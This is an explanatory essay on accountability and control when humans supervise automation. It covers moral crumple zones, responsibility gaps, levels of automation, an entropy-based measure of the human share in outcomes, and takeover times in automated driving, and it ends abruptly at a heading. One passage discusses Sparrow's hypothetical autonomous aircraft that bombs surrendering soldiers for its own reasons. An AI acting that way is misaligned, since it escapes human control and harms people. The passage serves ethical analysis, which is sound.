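# How human operators stay accountable while automation takes over their control

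## Accountability, control and the levels of automation

Automated systems now fly aircraft, run power plants, steer cars, pick out military targets and recommend medical treatment. Most have a human operator, such as a driver, pilot, analyst, police officer or clinician, who supervises the machine, approves its output or acts on it. When such a system causes harm, the operator must often answer for it, whether or not they could have changed the result. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have worked for decades on this mismatch between accountability and control.

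*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a 2015 proposal by the carmaker Tesla that a car driving itself should change lanes only after the driver had "signed off" by clicking the turn signal. The software would choose the manoeuvre, and the driver's click would serve as a signature. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee described a similar practice in offices, where people often rubber-stamp an algorithm's decision after looking at it for three to five seconds, so that the organisation can say a human decided (openparliament.ca). The witness called this "quasi-automation" and alleged that its purpose was to evade regulation.

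### Answering for an outcome and controlling it

Suppose the lane change ends in a collision with a motorcycle. Calling the driver "responsible" could mean several things, which need separate names.

Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome and to bear blame or penalty for it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) use Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their actions, the forum may question and judge them, and the actor may face consequences. For a driver, the forum might be an insurer, a police inquiry or a court. Liability is accountability that the law enforces through damages or punishment.

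A person can cause a harm without being to blame for it. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, imagine a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her as they would a scientist who dropped the tube on purpose. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, treat causal responsibility as a yes-or-no question: an actor is a cause if the actor's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the driver's click and the software both caused the collision. But supervised automation needs a finer measure, because it matters how much each contributed. It is more useful to measure a person's causal responsibility as the share of the outcome that their own contribution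 determines. A driver who would click yes to any proposal has a share close to zero, because the software has already determined almost all of the outcome.

Operators have effective control only if they can notice that the machine is wrong, know what to do about it, and do it in time, whatever their formal role. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the "final authority" over its operation. Elish points out that this wording has stood for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying. Porter and colleagues propose a criterion that would catch such mismatches between responsibility and control: a role should carry a duty only if the person in it can practically perform it. They give instantaneous human takeover of an autonomous vehicle as an example of a duty that fails this test.

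### How automation weakens control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly hold that blame is fair only if the person had control over what happened and knew the relevant facts. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies both conditions to machines. For ordinary devices, Matthias argues, the operating manual moves responsibility from the maker to the user. It specifies how the device will behave, so the user can predict its behavior and accepts the consequences of switching it on. Common knowledge about candles serves as an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect candles to explode.

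Automation erodes control through speed, scale and distance. Matthias gives the example of software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, which no person can supervise in real time. In another of Matthias's examples, a NASA technician remotely steering a vehicle on Mars loses it down a hole during a sandstorm. No one would blame the technician, because each radio signal takes twenty minutes to arrive. Limited attention also weakens control. Cummings (2014) reports in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that people find it very difficult to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, yet a monitoring job can require it for hours.

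Automation can leave operators knowing less, because the machine often has information that they do not. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes research on fighter cockpits in which software interprets the radar and sensor data and shows the pilot moving icons, already sorted into friend or foe. The pilot still decides whether to fire, but relies on information that the software selected. If an icon is wrong, the pilot may have nothing to check it against. Neural networks make this problem worse, because what they have learned is stored in a large number of numerical weights that no pilot or clinician can interpret.

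Operators can also fail to use information that was available to them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, without checking other evidence. A radiologist shows this bias by confirming a tumour that the software marked in error, or by overlooking one that it left unmarked. The term applies only when the operator could have checked other evidence. An official who has three seconds per case and approves everything is not showing automation bias, because there is no time to check.

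### The ten levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the best-known scale for how much of a decision a machine has taken over. It runs from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the human altogether. Three common phrases describe positions on this scale. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person can stop it. A person who can neither approve nor stop the action is out of the loop.

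| Level | What the computer does | Position of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Decides and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decides and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Decides and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Acts by itself unless the person vetoes within a set time | On the loop |
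| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop for that action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

Level 7 is a borderline case. The machine informs the operator only after it has acted, so the operator can at most stop what it does next. That may be enough with a slow industrial process, but it is useless with a missile.

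Tesla's lane change and the official with the rubber stamp are both at level 5. As Cummings observes, the scale mainly records who has the authority to make the final decision. That authority doesn't always match effective control, since an operator with an hour to veto at level 6 may have far more control than one with three seconds to approve at level 5. A single system can also be at several levels at once, because designers can automate information gathering, analysis, decision and action to different degrees. Sparrow's fighter pilot both decides to fire and fires, which puts that step near the bottom of the scale, while the analysis behind it is near the top. Saying that a human makes the final decision in that cockpit would be true, but it would leave out how much of the analysis is automated.

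The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* objects to the scale's assumption that more automation must mean less human control, citing drivers who choose for themselves whether to use automated parking. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how such models perform in realistic settings, acknowledge a frustrating discrepancy between the models' predictions and what operators in complex systems do. Cummings replies that the levels gave engineers a language for comparing designs and that nobody meant them as rigid design criteria. The levels do serve that purpose, but they cannot show whether a particular operator could have prevented a particular accident.

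### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

At 4 am on March 28, 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's primary cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to release pressure, both as designed. The valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. In Elish's account, no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed.

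The operators faced many alarms and had no direct gauge of the cooling-water level. They had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full while the water ran out. They concluded that the plant had too much water and switched off the remaining auxiliary pumps, which the automatic safety system had started. The reactor lacked adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Historical accounts attribute no deaths directly to the accident.

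Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story in May began by saying that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. The presidential commission on the accident, under John Kemeny, found systemic problems at the plant and called for more attention to how people and machines interact. The commission also wrote that the equipment was "sufficiently good that, except for human failures," the accident would have been a minor incident.

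Elish does not play down the human failures. Workers left the valves closed and cut off the feedwater, and operators disabled the last working safeguard through an override, a human decision that departs from what the machine does or recommends. The journalist Mike Gray argued in a 1999 television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. If Gray is right, the operators had a large causal responsibility, but they still had little effective control because the reading they relied on was misleading. It later emerged that managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and had told workers to cut corners when testing the valves to save time and money.

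Elish calls operators in this position moral crumple zones. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, these operators absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. The term can apply to an operator who is partly at fault, as long as their share of the blame exceeds their share of the control.

Certification rules help produce this result. Elish explains that under American standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over at the handover, when an automated system returns control to a person. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only component that can have malfunctioned. She applies this reasoning to the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 and expects the same pattern with self-driving cars, such as the Uber test vehicle that killed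 a pedestrian in 2018.

Operators do not always become crumple zones. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. After technicians entered commands in a rapid, incorrect sequence, the machine displayed an error suggesting that it had delivered no dose, so they repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. Elish argues that the technicians avoided blame because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already put the fault on the manufacturer, and because they could detect the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. She therefore expects crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. Her evidence, a handful of accidents and the American press coverage of them, establishes that the pattern occurs but not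 how often, and she does not address legal liability.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on safety research to argue that accidents arise from interactions across a whole system, sometimes without any single component failing, and that investigators should generally presume operators acted in good faith on the information they had. They add that some current AI safety methods shift the job of catching errors onto operators and users. Presuming good faith is a sensible way to begin an investigation, but investigators still need evidence of what a given operator was doing, because some operators are careless.

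### When nobody can fairly answer

At Three Mile Island, managers, designers and regulators could have answered for more than they did. In a responsibility gap, as Matthias describes it, nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility for a harm. For example, the Mars vehicle might steer itself, learn from the ground it has crossed which terrain is safe, and then drive into a hole. Neither the technician, who gave no command, nor the programmer, who wrote a sound algorithm, would meet those conditions, because the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered after landing.

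Matthias traces the loss of control through the history of programming. A conventional programmer can inspect every line of a program, and so is responsible for every error. Engineers train a neural network on examples, which leaves them no list of rules to correct. A system that keeps learning in use learns by trial and error, so its designers must allow it to make mistakes. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap. Putting a human expert in charge of each machine would not work in his example of software that diagnoses lung cancer, because the software is meant for places that have no expert. The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after delivery, since a maker can at least test a system whose behaviour is fixed before release.

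Sparrow applied the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own. He argues that the programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. They may have disclosed the risk, and a machine that really chooses can do things they did not foresee, much as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving their care. Sparrow grants that a commanding officer is responsible for existing weapons, just as an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells may go astray, but he thinks this reasoning fails once the weapon selects its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense either, unless it can suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not enough to bear blame themselves. Because a just war requires that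 someone can be held responsible for each death, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow concedes that human approval of each strike would avoid the problem, but only in the short to medium term. Combat keeps getting faster, enemies can attack the radio link to the operator, and any force that drops the human check gains an advantage over one that keeps it. His argument relies heavily on the assumption that the machine has reasons of its own, which is much stronger than assuming that it is unpredictable. Several philosophers also deny that a responsibility gap exists.

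The responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame, and the moral crumple zone concerns who receives it, so one accident can show both. Sparrow writes that armed forces could hold the commanding officer accountable for whatever the weapon does, but would then risk punishing officers for acts they could not control. Such an officer would be a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, taking the blame where there is a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense.

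A responsibility gap also differs from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed to a harm that nobody can work out each person's share of the responsibility. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate that problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had left the doors open, a colleague had not checked them and the designers had not included a warning light. Many people were to blame, and the difficulty was dividing the blame among them. The Three Mile Island accident is another example.

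For Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Matthias and Sparrow described only one gap out of at least four, and systems that learn nothing can produce them too:

- A culpability gap opens when nobody can fairly take the blame, as with an avoidable road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their own actions to others, as with a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a machine-assisted diagnosis.
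- A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, for instance because a private contractor's software shaped it.
- An active responsibility gap opens when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Requiring a signature may close one of these gaps but not another. If a hospital makes a doctor sign every diagnosis that its software produces, it will have someone to hold to account for a mistake, but the doctor will be no better able to tell the patient how the software reached its answer.

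## Measuring the human share in an outcome

A doctor who signs every diagnosis that a hospital's software produces contributes very little to those diagnoses. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure that contribution. The model calculates a person's causal responsibility, which is their average share in the outcome over many cases. The share ranges from 0, if the machine alone determines the outcome, to 1, if the machine has no effect on it. Douer and Meyer want designers and regulators to use this number to compare systems, and think it could also inform legal decisions.

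### Entropy and the ResQu formula

The model relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is:

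H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Douer and Meyer also use conditional entropy, written H(X/Y), which is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. It is zero if Y completely determines X and equals H(X) if Y is irrelevant to X.

In the model, Y₁…Yₘ stand for the machine's measurements, Yₐ for its analysis and Yₛ for the action it selects. The person has matching variables, written with an X. Z is the action that the person and machine together end up taking. The human share is then:

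Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

The denominator is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. Douer and Meyer assume that no random noise arises inside the combined system, so the remaining uncertainty can come only from the person. They also assume that the system is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its probabilities stay the same over time and can be worked out from a long enough record of its behaviour.

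In many real systems, the machine gives a yes-or-no classification and the person makes the decision. The formula then simplifies to H(X/Y) ÷ H(X), where Y is the machine's classification and X is the person's choice.

### A reviewer who sometimes departs from the machine

Suppose a machine recommends yes in half of cases and no in the rest. A reviewer makes the final decision and overrides the recommendation in a random 20% of cases.

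The final decision is yes in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 of cases, so its entropy is 1 bit. The decision matches the recommendation with probability 0.8, so knowing the recommendation reduces the uncertainty about the decision to −(0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8) = 0.464 + 0.258 = 0.722 bits. Dividing this by the decision's entropy of 1 bit gives a human share of about 0.72.

| How often the reviewer departs | Uncertainty left once the recommendation is known (bits) | Human share |
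|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 + 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.464 + 0.258 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.216 + 0.070 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.066 + 0.014 | 0.08 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer's share is 0.29, although they changed only 5% of the cases. The share is based on entropy rather than on the percentage of cases the reviewer decided, so rare changes that nobody could predict count heavily.

The share also depends on how often the machine recommends yes. If it recommends yes in only 10% of cases and the reviewer still decides against its recommendation 5% of the time, the final decision is yes in 14% of cases and has an entropy of 0.58 bits. The human share rises to 0.286 ÷ 0.584, or 0.49. Knowing how often officers accept a police risk score is therefore not enough to work out their share.

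The share measures influence, and its main weakness is that a person can have a great deal of influence without using any judgement. In the top row of the table, a reviewer who ignores the machine and decides by tossing a coin disagrees with it half the time and has a share of 1, the highest possible.

The formula counts only the part of a person's decisions that the machine's output could not have predicted, which gives equally awkward results in other cases. A reviewer who reverses every recommendation has a share of 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision perfectly. If the reviewer rejects every case, the decision never varies and the formula divides zero by zero, although the reviewer controls every outcome. If the reviewer and the machine are both always right, the reviewer's share is 0, even though the reviewer would have decided every case the same way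 alone.

### An operator who supervises a weapon

Douer and Meyer use the example of a weapon system that finds, classifies and attacks objects. Each object is either a target or "noise", meaning something that resembles a target but the system should not attack. The operator also observes the object, through a property the machine does not use. For example, the operator might look at a camera image while the machine analyses radar signals.

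Detection sensitivity, written d′, measures how well an observer can tell targets from noise. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average noise object on whatever scale the observer uses. An observer with no bias towards either answer classifies about 69% of objects correctly with a d′ of 1, and about 87% with a d′ of 2.3.

A rational operator treats the machine's classification as evidence, and so needs less evidence of their own before firing when the machine classifies an object as a target than when it classifies the object as noise. As the machine becomes more accurate, these two thresholds move further apart, until the operator's own observation rarely changes the decision.

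Douer and Meyer computed the human share for a setting in which one object in five is a target and the operator and designers agree on how bad each kind of error is. The operator's share falls below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and it is close to zero above triple. When the operator's sensitivity is more than triple the machine's, the operator's share is close to 100%. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the operator can already see.

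The human share is larger when the operator and the designers disagree about how serious different errors are. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share is under 10% when both use the same threshold for calling something a target, and 40–50% when their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. An operator who cares far more than the designers did about killing civilians should rely less on the machine's advice, even though the machine is better at identifying targets.

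At the extreme, the machine is the operator's only source of information. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses an example from Horowitz and Scharre. An operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on. The operator is formally in the loop and approves every shot, but the human share is zero because the light completely determines when the operator presses the button.

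Whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop also makes no difference in this model, because either way the operator weighs the same evidence and has the last word. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands for a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". The calculation supports them in that a right of approval guarantees no particular share in the outcome. It is less convincing about whether the two arrangements are equivalent, because the model leaves out time. If the operator doesn't decide in time, the attack goes ahead when the operator is on the loop but not when the operator is in the loop.

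### How people behave in the laboratory

The weapon calculation assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how accurate the machine is. To compare real people with this ideal, Douer and Meyer ran two laboratory experiments with students in Tel Aviv, most of them engineering undergraduates. The students played quality inspectors. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller than intact ones, though the heights overlapped. A small square turned red if an automated system classified the item as defective and green if intact. The student then accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether the choice was correct.

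Four items in ten were defective. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item. Every student worked through 100 items with each of two systems, and the first 50 were for practice.

One experiment had 60 participants. The researchers set the distance between the two sets of heights so that half the students had an easy task, with their own d′ at 2.3, and half had a hard one, with a d′ of 1. Everyone worked with both an accurate system (d′ of 2.3) and a poor one (d′ of 1). The other experiment had 30 participants, all with the hard task and two accurate systems. One system's threshold suited the students' payoffs. The other's threshold was so cautious that the system showed red for 80% of items, only about half of which were defective.

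In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) repeated the hard task with 30 pairs of students, one doing the work while the other watched. The table compares the share a rational person would have had with the share the researchers computed from the students' decisions.

| Experiment | Person's d′ | System's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share |
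|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 students | 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 60 students | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 60 students | 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 60 students | 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |
| 30 students, suitable threshold | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 43% |
| 30 students, overcautious threshold | 1 | 2.3 | 73% | 85% |
| 30 pairs | 1 | 1 | 69% | 81% |
| 30 pairs | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 49% |

The model ranks the conditions well, and it correctly predicted that people would rely much less on an accurate system whose threshold did not suit them. Its large error, which appeared in all three experiments, was for people with a hard task and a good system. They should have left almost everything to the system, but they determined between 43% and 49% of the outcome themselves.

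This extra influence made decisions worse. In the 60-student experiment, these participants and the accurate system together achieved a d′ of 2.0, while the system alone achieved 2.3. They would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light. Douer and Meyer attribute the result to people overestimating their own ability, which they say is common among people who perform badly. The participants trusted the system too little, which is the reverse of automation bias. The result shows that a larger human share can mean worse decisions, but not that busy operators would also trust a machine too little, because the students had nothing else to attend to and received feedback after every decision.

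The students also judged their own contribution by rating their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. With the hard task, their responsibility ratings averaged 4.3 for the poor system and 2.5 for the accurate one. With the easy task, the averages were 4.9 for the poor system and 3.9 for the accurate one. In the 30-student experiment, they were 4.2 for the overcautious system and 2.3 for the suitable one. When put on a common scale, the ratings and the measured shares followed almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six group averages.

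The ratings in Douer and Meyer's study support the claim that people can tell in which situations they contribute more. They do not show that people judge their contribution "quite accurately", as Douer and Meyer conclude. A student who determined 46% of the outcomes and rated their contribution 2.5 out of 7 could have believed the figure was 20% or 60%.

People seem to infer their own share largely from how good they think the machine is. In a statistical analysis of both experiments, the students' opinion of the system influenced their ratings more than their actual contribution did. In the experiment with pairs, the students doing the task underrated the poor system, judging it less able than themselves although its sensitivity equalled theirs. The students who watched them saw less difference than they did in how much the person contributed with each of the two systems.

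### Why an average cannot settle a single case

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly signals that a tank is empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead walk to the tank, climb a ladder and look inside. If the tank is empty, the check delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels.

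The sensors' alerts are correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that, about 90% of the time, they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. Even when an operator believes that a tank still contains milk, the alert has a 99.775% chance of being right. Flushing the tank then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels (0.00225 × 5,040), compared with about 748 for going to look. A rational operator therefore obeys every alert and has a human share of zero.

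The researchers then told five employees a story about a costly false alert. In the story, an operator complied with the alert at once, although the shift supervisor, who was out of the room, had filled the tank half an hour earlier. Of the employees, a supervisor and two managers held the operator fully responsible for the loss. Douer and colleagues call these responses anecdotal but consider the judgement mistaken, because the operator's share in the outcome was zero.

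But the zero is an average over all alerts, and the managers were judging a particular one. The 90% figure combines cases where the operator is guessing with cases where someone in the building knows the answer. Given the factory's costs, a check is worthwhile once the chance that the tank contains milk exceeds about 13%. A full tank lasts around four hours, so the supervisor who had just filled it had good reason to doubt the alert, and the operator could have asked. It is fair to question whether the operator should have thought to ask, but the average can't be used to decide that.

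Douer and Meyer acknowledge that entropy cannot be calculated from a single event, which supplies only one value for each variable. Their 2023 paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore offers two other measures for cases in which the person made the final choice. One is the person's share of the information behind the decision. The other is how reasonable the decision was, given that information.

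In one example, a machine classifies an item as a signal, such as a fault. Only 20% of items are signals, but the machine is fairly accurate, so based on its classification alone, the chance of a signal would be 72%. Based on the operator's own observation alone, it would be 1%. Combining both correctly gives 8%. The operator rejects the item, but it turns out to be a signal.

Douer and Meyer calculate the operator's share of the information by measuring how far the combined estimate is from the machine's estimate and the operator's. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The combined estimate is 0.58 from the machine's and 0.16 from the operator's, so the operator's share is 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%.

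The reasonableness of the decision depends on the value of each result. In the example, a correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. With an 8% chance of a signal, rejecting the item has an expected value of 7.6 points and accepting it has one of −8.4. The score for reasonableness is e raised to the expected value of the chosen action, divided by e raised to that of the best action. The operator rejected the item, which was the best action, so the score is 1. The operator supplied most of the information, overruled a machine that was right and caused a loss, but still made the best choice, which will be wrong in 8% of such cases.

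This comes much closer than the average share to what a disciplinary panel needs to know, but the reasonableness score has a technical flaw, because it depends on the units used to measure payoffs. In another of the paper's examples, two actions have nearly equal expected values and the slightly worse one scores 78%. Dividing all the payoffs by ten would raise that score to about 98%, although the choice would be the same.

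The calculation also requires facts that investigators rarely have. Douer and Meyer suggest applying it to the Swiss bank UBS but give no figures for the bank. UBS lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. An investigator would have to establish how often the warnings were false, how well employees could detect fraud on their own, and what they had seen at the time. The investigator would then have to put a value on each possible mistake.

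Stable conditions are just as hard to find outside a laboratory. In the experiments, the 50 practice items gave the students time to finish learning before the measurement began. Operators at work get tired, learn how the machine behaves and have their software updated, and any of these can change their share. Douer and Meyer recommend recalculating the share at different times to see whether it stabilizes.

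None of these measures includes the time available for a decision, which Douer and Meyer leave to future work. An official who accepts every recommendation has an average share of zero, whether they had no time to check the files, had time but never opened them, or checked every file and agreed with the machine. An investigator would need other evidence to tell which happened.

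## Watching an automated car and taking over in seconds

Douer and Meyer leave time out of their model, but researchers who study automated driving have measured it closely because a driver who must correct the car often has only a few seconds. Engineers grade automated cars on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver stays responsible for safe driving and has to watch the road the whole time and notice any failure without help. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals a handover, and must then take over in a scene they have not been watching.

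### Why people watch a reliable machine badly

When people watch for signals over a long period, they start to miss more of them and react more slowly to the rest. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they disagree about its cause. Watching may be too dull to keep a person alert, so demanding that it uses up their mental resources, or less rewarding than something else they could be doing. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes two experiments in which participants tracked a target in a driving-like task for about 12 minutes while responding to some signals and ignoring others. The results gave some support to all three explanations. The third explanation fits an operator alone in a car with a phone within reach.

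The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that operators are worse at detecting failures in a machine that seldom fails, and that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation. It calls this inadequate monitoring "automation complacency." The NTSB based these findings on a review of research for *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

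Driving studies mostly find that people become less attentive when they supervise an automated car, but they differ on how much. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) had people watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive, and they got worse at detecting them as the drive went on. The more recent *Mind the road* tested 28 people in one-hour simulated drives. Time had no overall effect on how fast they responded to hazards, but responses slowed slightly during automated driving and stayed stable during manual driving. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention when they supervised a self-driving car than when they drove.

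The psychologist Peter Hancock objects that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose an artificial monitoring task. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, replies that drivers also get worse at detecting critical events in realistic settings, as do people doing surveillance and military monitoring. Evidence from real roads is harder to collect. For *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tested drivers in four production cars. They point out that detection also declines in manual driving, and that the usual detection task was still unproven as a measure of vigilance in partially automated cars on the road.

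In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), participants detected hazards significantly later in the dark, particularly pedestrians approaching from the left. The 48 participants completed four simulated drives with six hazards in each.

A driver who looks up must also find the hazard, judge where it is heading and choose whether to brake or steer. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separates this response into two stages. How soon drivers looked at the road or pressed the button for manual driving depended mainly on how much they already knew about the situation. Their first deliberate steering or braking came later when they had less spare mental capacity. A driver can therefore grab the wheel quickly without yet understanding what is ahead.

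### How long drivers need

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. The time budget is the period from the request until the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what it can handle. The buffer is the part of the budget left after the takeover, when the driver has to slow down or steer clear.

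Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. One analysis they cite covers 520 cases from the literature, with mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Another covers 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, where the average was only 1.14 seconds. The review also gives these results from individual experiments:

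| Drivers and situation | Mean takeover time (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Young, urgent, light traffic, no other task | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| Young, urgent, dense traffic, no other task | 3.52 | 1.17 |
| Young, urgent, dense traffic, talking on the phone | 3.66 | 1.24 |
| Older, urgent, dense traffic, talking on the phone | 3.56 | 1.10 |
| All ages, urgent, light traffic, watching a video | 2.23 | 1.27 |
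| Young, not urgent, light traffic, reading | 3.61 | 1.79 |
| Older, not urgent, light traffic, reading | 4.33 | 1.84 |

The first four rows come from a single experiment. In it, dense traffic delayed young drivers by almost a second, and a phone conversation delayed them by much less. Comparisons between experiments are less reliable because the alerts and hazards differed.

Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In the second row, a driver two standard deviations slower than average needs almost six seconds, and Liang and colleagues note that the distributions usually have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment with no emergency, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

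Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, used seven seconds at 100 km/h, during which a car travels about 194 metres. Participants did a memory task while the car drove, and each went through nine takeovers. Every request to take over came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. People who expect a request within a minute are much more prepared than someone who has supervised a car for months without incident, so such experiments probably underestimate how long real takeovers take.

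Even so, some researchers think seven seconds is too short. Recommended budgets in the reviewed experiments range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that these budgets leave an average buffer of 6 seconds after a takeover of 2.65 seconds. In one experiment, drivers needed a buffer of at least four seconds to keep collisions below the researchers' limit. If the budget is very long, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm.

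On real roads, drivers often take over without any request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and examined 6,206 in which the driver was only keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged, though typically by less than a tenth of a second.

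The danger often continued after the driver took over. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet at their current speeds. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

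Drivers also caught things that the cars may have missed. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was clearly visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. This suggests that drivers can sometimes supervise a Level 2 car successfully. But a set of takeovers excludes the times when a driver should have taken over but did not, so it cannot show how often supervision fails.

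### The death of Elaine Herzberg

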